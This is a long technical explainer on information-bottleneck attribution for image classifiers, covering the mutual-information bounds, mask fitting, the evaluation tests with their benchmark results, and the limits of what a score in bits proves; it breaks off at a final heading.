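# Information-bottleneck methods for explaining neural network decisions, and what they cannot say without text or anatomical information

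## Attribution maps, mutual information and the bottleneck idea

Information-bottleneck attribution is a family of methods for explaining the decisions of trained neural networks, mostly networks that work on images. An image classifier passes pixel values through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called features, from the previous layer's numbers, and the last layer gives a score for every class. People can't tell from the features why the network made a decision, because there are too many of them and none has a name. A bottleneck method adds noise to the features at one layer and searches for the most noise that preserves the network's output. It then produces a heatmap that is bright where only a little noise can be added. The approach combines two older ideas, the attribution map and the information bottleneck.

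### What an attribution map shows

An attribution map is a heatmap that scores each part of an input by its importance to a model's output. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), a method that uses noise, and illustrated it with a map for a photograph of monkeys and a tree. The monkeys' faces score up to 3 bits per pixel and the tree scores close to zero, so the classifier could have reached the same answer without the tree.

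Nobody has a correct map to compare this one with, even though it looks sensible. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who already knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. Schulz and colleagues give the example of an image of a railway locomotive in which the heatmap highlights the tracks. The same heatmap could mean that the network learned to recognise trains by their tracks, in which case the map correctly shows something odd about the model, or that the network used the locomotive and the attribution method is bad.

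A pleasing map is weak evidence too. As Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, point out, a simple edge detector can produce a plausible heatmap without consulting the model at all. (Their own method, M2IB, uses a caption where IBA uses a class label.)

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

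In a simple example, an image has two pixels. A fair coin decides whether the left pixel is black or white, a second coin does the same for the right pixel, and the label Y is the colour of the left pixel.

Entropy measures uncertainty: H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). For a fair coin this comes to 1 bit, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit and the whole image X has 2. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning another:

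I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the entropy left in Y once X is known. The left pixel settles the label completely, so the two share 1 bit. The right pixel shares 0 bits with it. Now suppose that a faulty wire transmits the left pixel and flips its colour 11 times in 100. About half a bit of uncertainty about the label remains, and the noisy copy therefore carries only half a bit. Noise has removed information in a measurable amount.

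The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q: KL(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q). It is never negative, and it is zero when the two agree. Before we see the image, the labels "black" and "white" are equally likely. Once we see that the left pixel is white, "white" has probability 1, and the divergence of the new distribution from the old is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The average of this divergence over everything we might see equals the mutual information, and the bottleneck methods compute it in this form.

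### The bottleneck objective

Shannon built information theory to measure transmission and deliberately left meaning out of it. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed a way to define which information in a signal is relevant, namely the information it provides about a second variable. For example, a recording of speech has far more entropy than a transcript of the words. If the second variable is the words, most of the information in the recording can be discarded, but if it is the speaker's identity, a different part of the recording must be kept.

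Formally, the method squeezes the input X into a compressed representation Z and looks for the Z that maximises

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

The first part is the fit term, which is large when Z predicts the target Y well. The second is the compression term, which charges for every bit that Z retains about the input, at a price of β per bit. Since Z comes from X alone, it can never hold more information about Y than X does. In the two-pixel world the trade-off looks like this:

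| Z keeps | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;X) | Value at β = 0.5 | Value at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both pixels | 1 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| left pixel | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| right pixel | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a moderate β, the best Z keeps the left pixel and drops the right one, as an explanation should. At β = 2, the penalty on information outweighs its benefit and the best Z is empty, so setting β too high removes real evidence.

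In the original paper, Tishby and colleagues minimise I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y), so β weights relevance and a large value means little compression. The form above, in which a large β means strong compression, comes from *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016), and both IBA and M2IB follow it.

### Why the features need noise

The compression term fails for an ordinary trained network because the network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same features. A real number has unlimited digits, so arbitrarily fine variations in a feature can encode the entire input. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that with continuous inputs the mutual information between input and features is infinite for almost every choice of weights. Their theorem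 covers networks whose activation function (the non-linear step a layer applies to each number) is either smooth, such as tanh, or the leaky ReLU. It does not cover step functions or the ordinary ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. With these functions, the objective can stay flat over ranges of weights and then jump, so gradients are little help in optimizing it.

Treating the data as a finite list of images still does not make the mutual information between images and their features useful for comparing networks. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, show that for n equally likely images it equals log n, whatever the weights, provided that no two images have identical features. With 1,024 images, it is 10 bits for both an excellent classifier and one with random weights.

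Adding noise fixes this by blurring the fine digits. A normally distributed feature with variance 3, plus independent normal noise with variance 1, carries ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit about its clean value. If the noise variance rises to 3, it carries half a bit. The amount now depends on the features and the noise, so an optimiser can adjust it. Noisy representations have become the standard choice in variational bottleneck work, according to the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), although deterministic variants exist. However, a figure in bits then describes the network together with the chosen noise model, rather than the network alone.

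### Two bounds that make the objective computable

Even with noise, neither term is easy to calculate. The compression term needs the overall distribution p(z) of the noisy features, which means averaging over every possible image. Alemi and colleagues replace p(z) with a simple stand-in r(z), such as a normal distribution, and obtain an upper bound:

I(Z;X) ≤ average over x of KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) )

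The overshoot equals KL(p(z)‖r(z)), so a poor stand-in exaggerates the amount of information and never understates it.

For the fit term they use a decoder q(y|z), which is a network that predicts the label from Z. Its predictions give a lower bound:

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|z)

The average of −log q(y|z) is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Since H(Y) is constant, a low cross-entropy guarantees a good fit. The task is then to minimise cross-entropy plus β times the KL term. Both approximations are conservative, since they can understate the fit and overstate the information passed, but not the reverse.

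### A bottleneck after training, during training, and one made of concepts

Alemi and colleagues built their bottleneck into the network during training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it cut the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. When they raised β beyond about 0.01, the error rose sharply because the bottleneck passed fewer than the log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits needed to tell ten digits apart. The best results came with roughly 10 to 100 bits. Amjad and Geiger doubt that the bottleneck principle explains successes of this kind, which they attribute to the added noise, the replacement of the mutual-information terms with better-behaved bounds, and the inclusion of the decision rule.

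A network trained with a bottleneck is a different network, so its bottleneck cannot explain a model that a hospital already runs. IBA inserts the bottleneck after training, keeps the weights frozen and changes only the amount of noise at each feature. The resulting map describes how the existing model behaves with noise in one layer.

A concept bottleneck is a layer whose units stand for concepts that people have named in advance, such as "striped wing" or "enlarged heart". The network predicts those concepts from the image and then computes the class from them alone. An information bottleneck instead limits the number of bits that pass through, without attaching names to them.

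### How researchers test a map

Without a correct map to compare with, researchers fall back on indirect tests, and each has a known way of going wrong.

Overlap tests compare the bright area of an attribution map with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. A common score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Schulz and colleagues instead count the pixels inside a box, take the same number of highest-scored pixels from the map and report the fraction of these that falls inside the box. On their ImageNet photographs, where no box fills more than a third of the image, a map of random scores gets 0.167. They decided against adding up the scores inside the box because a few extreme pixels could dominate the sum. Overlap with a box measures agreement with the person who drew it, so if a network recognises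 trains by their tracks, a faithful map of that network would fail the test.

Deletion tests use the model itself to evaluate an attribution map. The tester cuts the image into tiles, ranks them by their relevance in the map, replaces them one by one with a constant colour and records how the probability of the class falls. If the map is good, removing the most relevant tiles first makes the probability fall quickly. A quick fall alone can mislead, because networks are sensitive to small disturbances and replacing a tile may change the output even if the tile contained no evidence. Schulz and colleagues therefore repeat the test, removing the least relevant tiles first, which should keep the probability high for a long time. They score the map by the area between the two curves.

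Both curves share a deeper problem because a photograph full of grey squares resembles nothing in the training data, and the model may fail on it for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet. Replacing 90% of the pixels at random cut their classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

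Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left and measures its accuracy. A steeper drop in accuracy indicates a better map. Under this test, several popular gradient methods did no better than a random ranking. Retraining takes considerable computation, and the network being tested is no longer the one the map was meant to explain. Redundancy can also hide the effect of deleting a pixel. If the two pixels of the toy image always had the same colour, deleting one would not lower accuracy.

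Song, Cha and Seo (2023) raise a more damaging objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Blurring a finished map adds no information about the model, yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. They use the same two-pixel world to prove that this can happen. Half the maps rank the left pixel first and half the right, depending on the model. The map then carries 1 bit of information about the model, and deleting the top pixel leaves the label readable in half the cases. If every map is overwritten with "left pixel first", the maps carry no information about the model, but the deletions always destroy the label, so ROAR rates them better. On bird photographs, deleting half of the pixels at random left an accuracy of 71%, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left 28%, although neither pattern depended on a model. ROAR appears to favour solid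 blobs, which matters here because bottleneck maps differ in how smooth they are. For example, in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing a pixel-level bottleneck map was enough to bring its ROAR result level with two smoother rivals.

Weight randomisation, a check introduced in earlier work by Adebayo and others, is the least demanding of the tests. The tester replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputes the map. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned. Schulz and colleagues found that maps from two established methods, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, stayed similar even with a large part of the weights randomised. A bad map can also pass, because the test checks only whether the map depends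 on the weights.

### Where the information lies and what it is

All of these tests check whether the region a map highlights is the region that matters. A map could do well on all of them and its reader could still misunderstand what the network detected there. For example, a map that highlights a monkey's face doesn't show whether the network responds to the eyes, the texture of the fur or a patch of brown.

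Mutual information cannot show what the needed information is, because it measures only how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note, its value stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling. If black and white are swapped in the representation of the left pixel, the representation still carries exactly 1 bit about the label. Finding where the needed information lies is therefore a separate problem from finding what it is, and a bottleneck on image features is designed to solve the first.

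## Adding noise to a trained network to find what it needs

IBA locates the information a frozen network needs to predict a chosen class by searching for the most noise it can add to the network's features without losing that prediction. Before the search, Schulz and colleagues choose a layer for the noise, measure the usual feature values there, and decide how to quantify the information that gets past the noise.

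### Choosing a layer and measuring its features

A layer of a convolutional network outputs a feature map, which is a stack of grids, one per channel. Each grid position corresponds to a patch of the image. Schulz and colleagues used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, ImageNet classifiers with 16 and 50 layers of weights that were standard test models at the time. They added the noise after layer conv4_1 in VGG-16 and after conv3_4 in ResNet-50. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, both layers output 512 channels on a 28 × 28 grid, with one grid position for every 8 × 8 block of pixels. That makes 401,408 features.

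Both are middle layers, and the choice is a compromise. Features in deep layers combine information from large parts of the image, so their position in the grid is a less precise guide to where the evidence came from. Deep grids are also coarser, and stretching them to the size of the photograph gives a blurry map. In *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*, Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa (2025) compared by eye the maps from five layers of a deepfake video detector built on the Xception network. They chose an early layer, whose maps still showed edges and textures, because the maps from the deepest layers were too diffuse to locate a doctored patch of a face. Their comparison shows which maps people can read, but not which are correct. Choosing too early a layer causes a different problem, which comes from the way IBA estimates information.

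The noise has to resemble ordinary feature values, so the method runs the network on a large sample of images, without using their labels, and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature. According to the documentation of *IBA.pytorch*, the library that Schulz and colleagues released for the method, 10,000 images usually give a decent estimate. The library also sets a minimum of 0.01 for σ. Without a minimum, a feature that hardly ever varies could get an enormous score for a tiny deviation. The estimates hold for one set of weights, so anyone who trains the model further has to recompute them.

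A feature has the value R for the image under study. Its standardised activation r = (R − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, measures how unusual that value is. An r of 0 means that the value equals the mean, and an r of 2 means that it is two standard deviations above the mean.

### Replacing signal with noise

The noisy feature Z is a blend of the real value and a random one:

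Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

The random value ε comes from a normal distribution with the feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mask λ has one entry for every feature. The later layers receive the feature unchanged when λ = 1 and only noise in its place when λ = 0.

Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 across many images, and its value for this image is 4. With λ = 0.9, the later layers receive a random number close to the true value, centred on 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the centre moves to 3 and the standard deviation grows to 0.5. With λ = 0, the centre is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, whatever the image contains.

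The formula reduces the signal as it adds noise because training has fitted the later layers to values in a certain range. Adding noise to the full signal would produce more extreme values than those layers normally receive, and the prediction might fail for that reason alone. However, the variance of Z matches that of R exactly only when λ is 0 or 1. If λ is 0.5 for every image, signal and noise each contribute a quarter of the original variance, so Z has half the variance of R. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that Z does not in general have the mean and variance of R, because the mask depends on the image.

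### An upper bound on the information that passes

The compression term for this bottleneck is I[R,Z], the mutual information between the clean features and the noisy ones. It measures how far, on average, the distribution of the noisy features given the clean ones, p(z|r), is from their distribution over all possible images, p(z). p(z|r) is a normal distribution with mean λR + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ, but p(z) is intractable.

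Schulz and colleagues therefore use the approach of Alemi and colleagues and put a simple distribution q(z) in its place. Their q(z) treats every feature as independent and normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm gives the bound in a few lines:

I[R,Z] = average of log( p(z|r) / p(z) )

= average of log( p(z|r) / q(z) ) − average of log( p(z) / q(z) )

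= average over R of KL( p(z|r) ‖ q(z) ) − KL( p(z) ‖ q(z) )

≤ average over R of KL( p(z|r) ‖ q(z) )

The last step holds because a KL divergence is never negative. The final expression is the information loss, L_I, and IBA minimises it in place of the true mutual information. (In the main text of the paper, the two distributions in the subtracted term are the wrong way round. The derivation in the appendix has them in the order given here.)

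The bound can overestimate the information in a single feature. If the clean feature is normally distributed and λ is 0.5 for every image, signal and noise have equal variance, and the exact mutual information is ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits. The information loss is 0.64 bits, which is 0.14 bits too high because q(z) has twice the variance of the actual Z.

Dependence between features adds to the overshoot. If two channels always have the same value, the second adds no information, but treating them as independent in q(z) counts the same information twice. In his review of the method, *Why did my Neural Network do that?*, Elflein calls independence a strong assumption for convolutional features and warns that regions the network does not need could receive positive scores as a result. He therefore advises care with the bright parts of a map. The overshoot does not make the dark parts misleading,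 because information with an upper bound of zero must itself be zero. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the network does not need a region with a score of zero, but this guarantee holds only under certain conditions.

The overestimate grows in layers closer to the input, which is why IBA cannot just use the first layer and its fine grid. When the estimate is too high, the penalty is also too high, and the search removes features that the network needs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* shows this with a photograph of a broom. As the bottleneck moves from conv4_1 of VGG-16 back to conv1_1, the information spreads evenly over the image and the broom disappears from the map.

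### The score of a single feature

Both distributions in the information loss are normal, and the KL divergence between two normal distributions has a standard formula. For means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂ it is

ln(s₂/s₁) + [s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²] / (2s₂²) − ½

Here s₁ is (1 − λ)σ, s₂ is σ, and the means differ by λ(R − μ). After substitution μ and σ cancel, and the score of a feature depends only on its mask value and its standardised activation:

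score = −ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²r²] − ½ nats

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, turns nats into bits. For λ = 0.5 and r = 2, for example, the score is 0.693 + 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.818 nats, or 1.18 bits. Four cases show how the two quantities interact:

| Mask value | Feature at its average (r = 0) | Feature two standard deviations away (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 0.46 bits | 1.18 bits |
| λ = 0.9 | 2.61 bits | 4.94 bits |

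At the same mask value, an unusual activation scores higher than an ordinary one because its noisy version lies further from the mean of q(z). A feature at exactly its average still has a positive score. With λ = 0.5, for example, the later layers receive a value that varies less around the average than q(z) does, and this narrowing counts as information. At λ = 0 the score is exactly zero for any r. As λ approaches 1, the term −ln(1 − λ) grows without limit, which matches the infinite information of a network without noise.

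To draw the map, IBA adds the scores of all 512 channels at each grid position, then enlarges the resulting 28 × 28 grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points smoothly. The sum doesn't show which channels contributed, so a position where one channel carries 8 bits looks the same as one where forty channels carry a fifth of a bit each.

### Fitting the mask to one image

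The remaining task is to find the mask. In the version that Schulz and colleagues call the Per-Sample Bottleneck, an optimiser fits a new mask to every image by minimising

L = L_CE + β L_I

where L_CE is the cross-entropy for the class that the user wants explained. Cross-entropy stands in for the fit term I[Y,Z]. The replacement is well founded when there is only one image to explain, since *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* includes a proof that, in a small neighbourhood around the image, minimising the one maximises the other.

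In the two-pixel world, where the label is the colour of the left pixel, adding noise to the right pixel's feature lowers the information loss without changing the cross-entropy, so λ for that feature falls to 0. Noise in the left pixel's feature makes the label harder to predict, so its λ settles where a little more noise would increase the cross-entropy as much as it reduces the penalty.

For real networks Schulz and colleagues settled on the following recipe.

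Each mask value λ must lie between 0 and 1, but optimisers work best with unrestricted numbers, so the method adjusts a number α for each feature and computes λ = sigmoid(α) = 1/(1 + e^(−α)). Every α starts at 5, which makes λ about 0.993. At first, the bottleneck therefore has no practical effect, and ResNet-50 keeps its ordinary accuracy of 76.0%. Optimisation then removes information from the intact network.

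The optimiser is Adam, a standard algorithm that adapts the step size for each parameter. It takes ten steps with a learning rate of 1, which would be far too high for training a network. The library's documentation notes that a high rate is acceptable with so few steps. It is also useful, because Adam typically moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate in each step. At a rate of 1, ten steps can bring α from 5 to around −5, where λ is 0.007 and the feature is nearly all noise. Each step uses ten copies of the image with different random noise, so that one unlucky draw does not determine which features survive. One map therefore takes 100 runs of the network, about as many as SmoothGrad, an older method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

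Pooling layers summarise each block of values with a single number, and some convolutions skip positions, so later layers ignore part of what they receive. A mask that can vary freely from one position to the next overfits to the pattern of skipped positions, which leaves a visible grid in the map. To prevent this, Schulz and colleagues blur the mask at every step of the search with a Gaussian kernel, usually with a standard deviation of one grid position. Blurring only the finished map would hide the grid, but the mask would still be overfitted. Blurring during the search also averages the gradients over neighbouring positions.

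Schulz and colleagues set β, the weight on the information loss, to 10/k, where k is the number of features (401,408 here). Cross-entropy is one number per image, whereas the information loss is a sum over all k features and would otherwise dominate. With this β, the penalty is 10 times the average information per feature, in nats. By the closed-form score, that average is about 5 nats under the starting mask, so the penalty starts near 50. The cross-entropy of a class that the network predicts with 90% probability is only 0.1, so most of the early progress comes from adding noise wherever it doesn't harm the prediction.

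On ResNet-50, raising β from 1/k to 10/k lowers the average information loss per feature from 0.248 to 0.098. At 100/k the loss falls to 0.019, but this setting destroys evidence that the network needs, and accuracy drops to 42.7%. The ratios between these losses are more reliable than their absolute values, because the same table lists 2.5 for the starting mask, half the value given by the closed-form score.

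At the recommended 10/k, accuracy rises to 98.4%, compared with 76.0% for the untouched network. The search is given the correct label and can raise its probability by adding noise to features that favour other classes. Schulz and colleagues interpret the high probability after the search as a sign that it removed only evidence against the class. A map for a misclassified photograph can therefore show the evidence for the right answer without explaining the network's mistake.

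Recent methods still use the basic design. *TIB* (Huang, Liu and Jiao, 2026), a method for models that combine images and text, blends features with random noise through a learned mask, but adds a small network that sets the strength of the noise for each sample. Wen and colleagues describe a method called NIB that removes two of the design's more awkward parts, the random noise and β.

### The Readout Bottleneck

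Running the network 100 times per map is slow for a large collection of images. Schulz and colleagues therefore offer a second version, the Readout Bottleneck, in which another neural network predicts the mask directly.

The classifier first processes the image without noise while the method collects feature maps from five depths, including the final layer. The method resizes these maps to the grid of the bottleneck layer and feeds them to the readout network, whose three convolutional layers output a λ for each feature. The kernels cover only one grid position, so the network treats each position separately. It can still use information from distant parts of the image because the resized deep features summarise large areas. During training, the classifier then processes the image again with the noise in place. The optimiser adjusts only the readout network, leaving the classifier frozen,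 to lower the same loss as before, averaged over the whole ImageNet training set. After training, producing a map requires only one pass through the classifier and the readout network.

The readout network receives no label, so it cannot fit the mask to the correct class. As a result, at β = 10/k, ResNet-50's accuracy falls to 66.0% with a Readout mask but rises to 98.4% with a Per-Sample mask. Even with the weakest penalty, Readout masks bring it to only 76.1%, about the same as the unmodified network. For the same reason, users cannot use the Readout version to examine why the network might have chosen another class, as they can with the Per-Sample version.

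Schulz and colleagues generally recommend the Per-Sample version, which did better in their tests and needs only the mean and variance of the features, while the Readout version has to be trained. Once trained, the Readout version is faster. Solopova and colleagues tried both on their deepfake detector and also preferred the Per-Sample version, finding the Readout maps less clear and less consistent. They judged the maps by eye. They trained the readout network for ten epochs on material from a few hundred videos, so a larger training set might have narrowed the gap.

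The Per-Sample version has its own weaknesses. Because the noise is random, two runs on the same image can give slightly different maps. If a photograph contains several objects of the same class, one may be enough for the prediction. The search can then add noise to the others, so they appear dark in the map even though the network would have recognised any of them.

### How IBA did in the 2020 tests

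Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten other attribution methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The strongest of these were Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients; GuidedGrad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation; and, on VGG-16, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes relevance backwards through the network by special rules. The table gives the main results. The deletion test used 14 × 14-pixel tiles, and higher scores are better in every column.

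| Method | Box test, ResNet-50 | Box test, VGG-16 | Deletion test, ResNet-50 | Deletion test, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 | 0.541 | 0.517 |
| GuidedGrad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.576 |
| LRP (setting with the best box score) | not run | 0.441 | not run | 0.467 |
| IBA Per-Sample, β = 1/k | 0.606 | 0.566 | 0.573 | 0.583 |
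| IBA Per-Sample, β = 10/k | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| IBA Readout, β = 10/k | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.536 | 0.536 |

On the 11,849 ImageNet photographs of the box test, the Per-Sample version scored 0.620 on ResNet-50 and 0.593 on VGG-16. The best rivals scored 0.468 and 0.441, so its lead was 0.152 on both networks. The Readout version scored slightly higher than the best rival on ResNet-50 and slightly lower on VGG-16.

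This was IBA's most impressive result, but the test has little to do with explanation. Elflein points out that the score does not depend on the network. A program that draws boxes around objects and fills them with random scores would do very well without explaining anything about the network. LRP, the best of the other methods on VGG-16, is one of the two methods whose maps hardly changed when Schulz and colleagues randomised much of the network.

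The ranking also depends on the score used. The 2020 test used only the highest-ranked pixels and did not measure how much heat lay outside the box. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* proposes a score that includes this heat by repeating the measurement at many thresholds. On 1,000 photographs with VGG-16, IBA scored 0.356 and Guided Backpropagation scored 0.421, whereas in the 2020 test IBA had scored 0.593 and Guided Backpropagation 0.373. The paper attributes IBA's lower result to the coarse resolution of its maps, which a bottleneck on the pixels avoids.

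The deletion test involves the network, and IBA's lead there was much smaller. The score is the area between the two deletion curves, which Schulz and colleagues scaled so that untouched photographs are at 1 on average and fully erased ones at 0. With 14 × 14 tiles on ResNet-50, GuidedGrad-CAM came first by 0.004, which is practically a tie. This was the only one of the six comparisons that IBA did not win. In the other three deletion comparisons, IBA's Per-Sample version led by 0.008 to 0.027.

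Even this small lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because Schulz and colleagues chose IBA's settings with a grid search that targeted the deletion score. For the rival methods they used the inventors' suggested settings, except for LRP, which they adjusted until its maps looked best. The choice of β probably did not decide the result, since 1/k and 10/k give almost the same scores, but they also tuned the learning rate, the number of steps and the smoothing in this way. The box test does not have this problem because they did not tune for it.

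Sensitivity-n, another test that uses the network, checks whether a map gives higher total scores to sets of pixels whose removal lowers the class score more. The tester sets n randomly chosen pixels to zero, records the drop in the class score, and adds up the map's scores for those pixels. After 100 random choices for each value of n, the tester computes the correlation between the drops and the totals. When Schulz and colleagues removed single pixels, all the methods had correlations close to zero, so the test barely distinguished them. Removing tiles of 8 × 8 pixels gave higher correlations, and the Per-Sample version did best on both networks once the tiles covered more than about 2,000 of the 50,176 pixels. Occlusion did best for smaller areas, as expected, because it covers one tile at a time and uses the drop in the class score as the tile's score, which is the same quantity the test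 measures.

Schulz and colleagues also ran the weight randomisation check on 200 images, comparing the maps before and after randomisation with a similarity index that equals 1 for identical maps. Randomising only the classifier's last layer lowered the index by about 0.4 for IBA and by somewhat more for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, another gradient method. IBA's maps therefore depend on what the network has learned. Schulz and colleagues say the result means little for the Readout version, because they did not retrain the readout network after randomising the classifier.

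## What a score in bits proves and what it leaves open

IBA's one firm guarantee concerns the dark parts of the map. If the information loss at a location is zero, the later layers received only noise there and the network still predicted the chosen class. The network therefore doesn't need the features at that location, as long as it has the features that the mask let through elsewhere. Schulz and colleagues contrast this with other methods, which cannot guarantee that a network ignores a locomotive with a low score. If the locomotive is dark in an IBA map, the network doesn't need it but may still use it.

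The guarantee also holds only if the network still makes the same prediction after the noise is added. When Schulz and colleagues raised β to 1000/k or more on ResNet-50, where k is the number of features, the search discarded all the information, although the network clearly needed part of the image. The map was uniform, and the correct class had a probability of 0. A reader therefore has to know the class probability after the search before drawing conclusions from a dark region.

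In their abstract, Schulz and colleagues extend the guarantee to regions that score close to zero, but their proof covers only scores of exactly zero. The mask value λ comes from a sigmoid, so it never reaches 0. For a small λ, a feature scores roughly λ²(1 + r²/2) nats, where r is its standardised activation. If the search brought every α down to −5, the average feature would score only 0.00007 nats and the map would look black. But over 401,408 features, these scores add up to 27 nats, or 39 bits, and picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes only about 10 bits. A network probably can't use a signal that faint, but the bound alone does not rule it out.

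### Not needed, but still used

Schulz and colleagues say themselves that the network might still use information from a zero-scored area when there is no noise. A photograph of two dogs shows how this can happen. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.98 when both animals are visible, 0.97 when only one is, and 0.02 when neither is. Suppose also that letting one dog's features through adds 0.2 to the loss, after multiplying by β. The search then compares four options:

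| Features that pass | Probability of "dog" | Cross-entropy | Information penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both dogs | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| left dog | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| right dog | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| neither | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0 | 3.91 |

The best options keep one dog and replace the other with noise. If the left dog remains, the right one is dark in the map, even though without the noise the network uses it to raise the probability from 0.97 to 0.98. Another run with different random noise could keep the right dog instead. Both maps would be correct, but combining their dark areas would wrongly suggest that the network needed neither dog. The guarantee applies to all the dark features of one map together, not to dark features combined from several maps.

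Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, tested this kind of redundancy on a network trained on ImageNet. They started with an image of random noise and used the network to generate two patches, adjusting the pixels until either patch alone gave the same class score as both together. They then measured the correlation between the two patches' attributions across many such images. A method that divides the credit evenly should have a high correlation. IBA's was −0.223, so when one patch received more credit, the other tended to receive less. Extremal Perturbations, a method that searches for the smallest part of the image that preserves the prediction, had a correlation of −0.680.

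IBA's weaker preference for one patch may come from its penalty, which rises steeply as λ approaches 1. For a feature two standard deviations from its mean, the penalty is 4.94 bits at λ = 0.9, while two such features at λ = 0.5 have a total penalty of only 2.36 bits. Two noisy copies of the evidence can therefore have a lower penalty than one clean copy, so the search will sometimes keep part of each.

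The bright part of an IBA map is thus sufficient for the prediction, but it need not include all the evidence. Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, proposed a variant, Inverse IBA, that looks for all of it. Here the mask marks features for removal, and the search tries to destroy the prediction by marking as few as possible. It minimises

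L = β L_I − L_CE

where the cross-entropy L_CE now comes from a run in which noise replaces the marked features. In the example with two dogs, marking both gives 0.40 − 3.91 = −3.51. Marking one gives 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17, which is worse than marking nothing, so Inverse IBA highlights both dogs.

In one chest X-ray with an enlarged heart, Inverse IBA highlighted both sides of the heart. Removing that area changed the output more than removing an equally large area chosen by IBA. In another X-ray, doctors had graded the severity of disease in six lung regions, and the task was to explain why a model had detected grade 3, the highest. IBA highlighted two grade 3 regions, which were enough for the prediction, while Inverse IBA highlighted every grade 3 region and one grade 1 region. Inverse IBA may therefore include areas that a doctor would not count as evidence for the finding.

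Ordinary IBA has the opposite fault. *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2021) reports that the method located signs of Covid-19 well but tended to underestimate the region that contributed to the diagnosis, and attributes this to the objective, which minimises information.

### A feature's location is not a pixel's location

The guarantee applies to features in a middle layer, but people read the map as if it applied to pixels. Counting back through the convolutions and pooling steps of VGG-16 shows that a feature at conv4_1 depends on 60 × 60 pixels, an area 56 times as large as its 8 × 8 block of the map. A pixel in a dark part of the map can therefore still affect a bright feature nearby. Painting the dark areas of the photograph black would change some of the bright features too, and the guarantee does not ensure that the prediction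 would stay the same.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* points out that adding up the channels and enlarging the grid only approximates the information in the pixels. In the paper's photograph of a broom, IBA also highlighted a rubbish bin and areas around the image.

The approximation fails altogether when positions in the layer do not correspond to positions in the input. The same paper applied IBA to a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Such a network reads a text word by word and carries a summary forward. In the example shown, IBA gave every word of the review a high score, so the reader could not tell which words mattered.

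### What the bits measure

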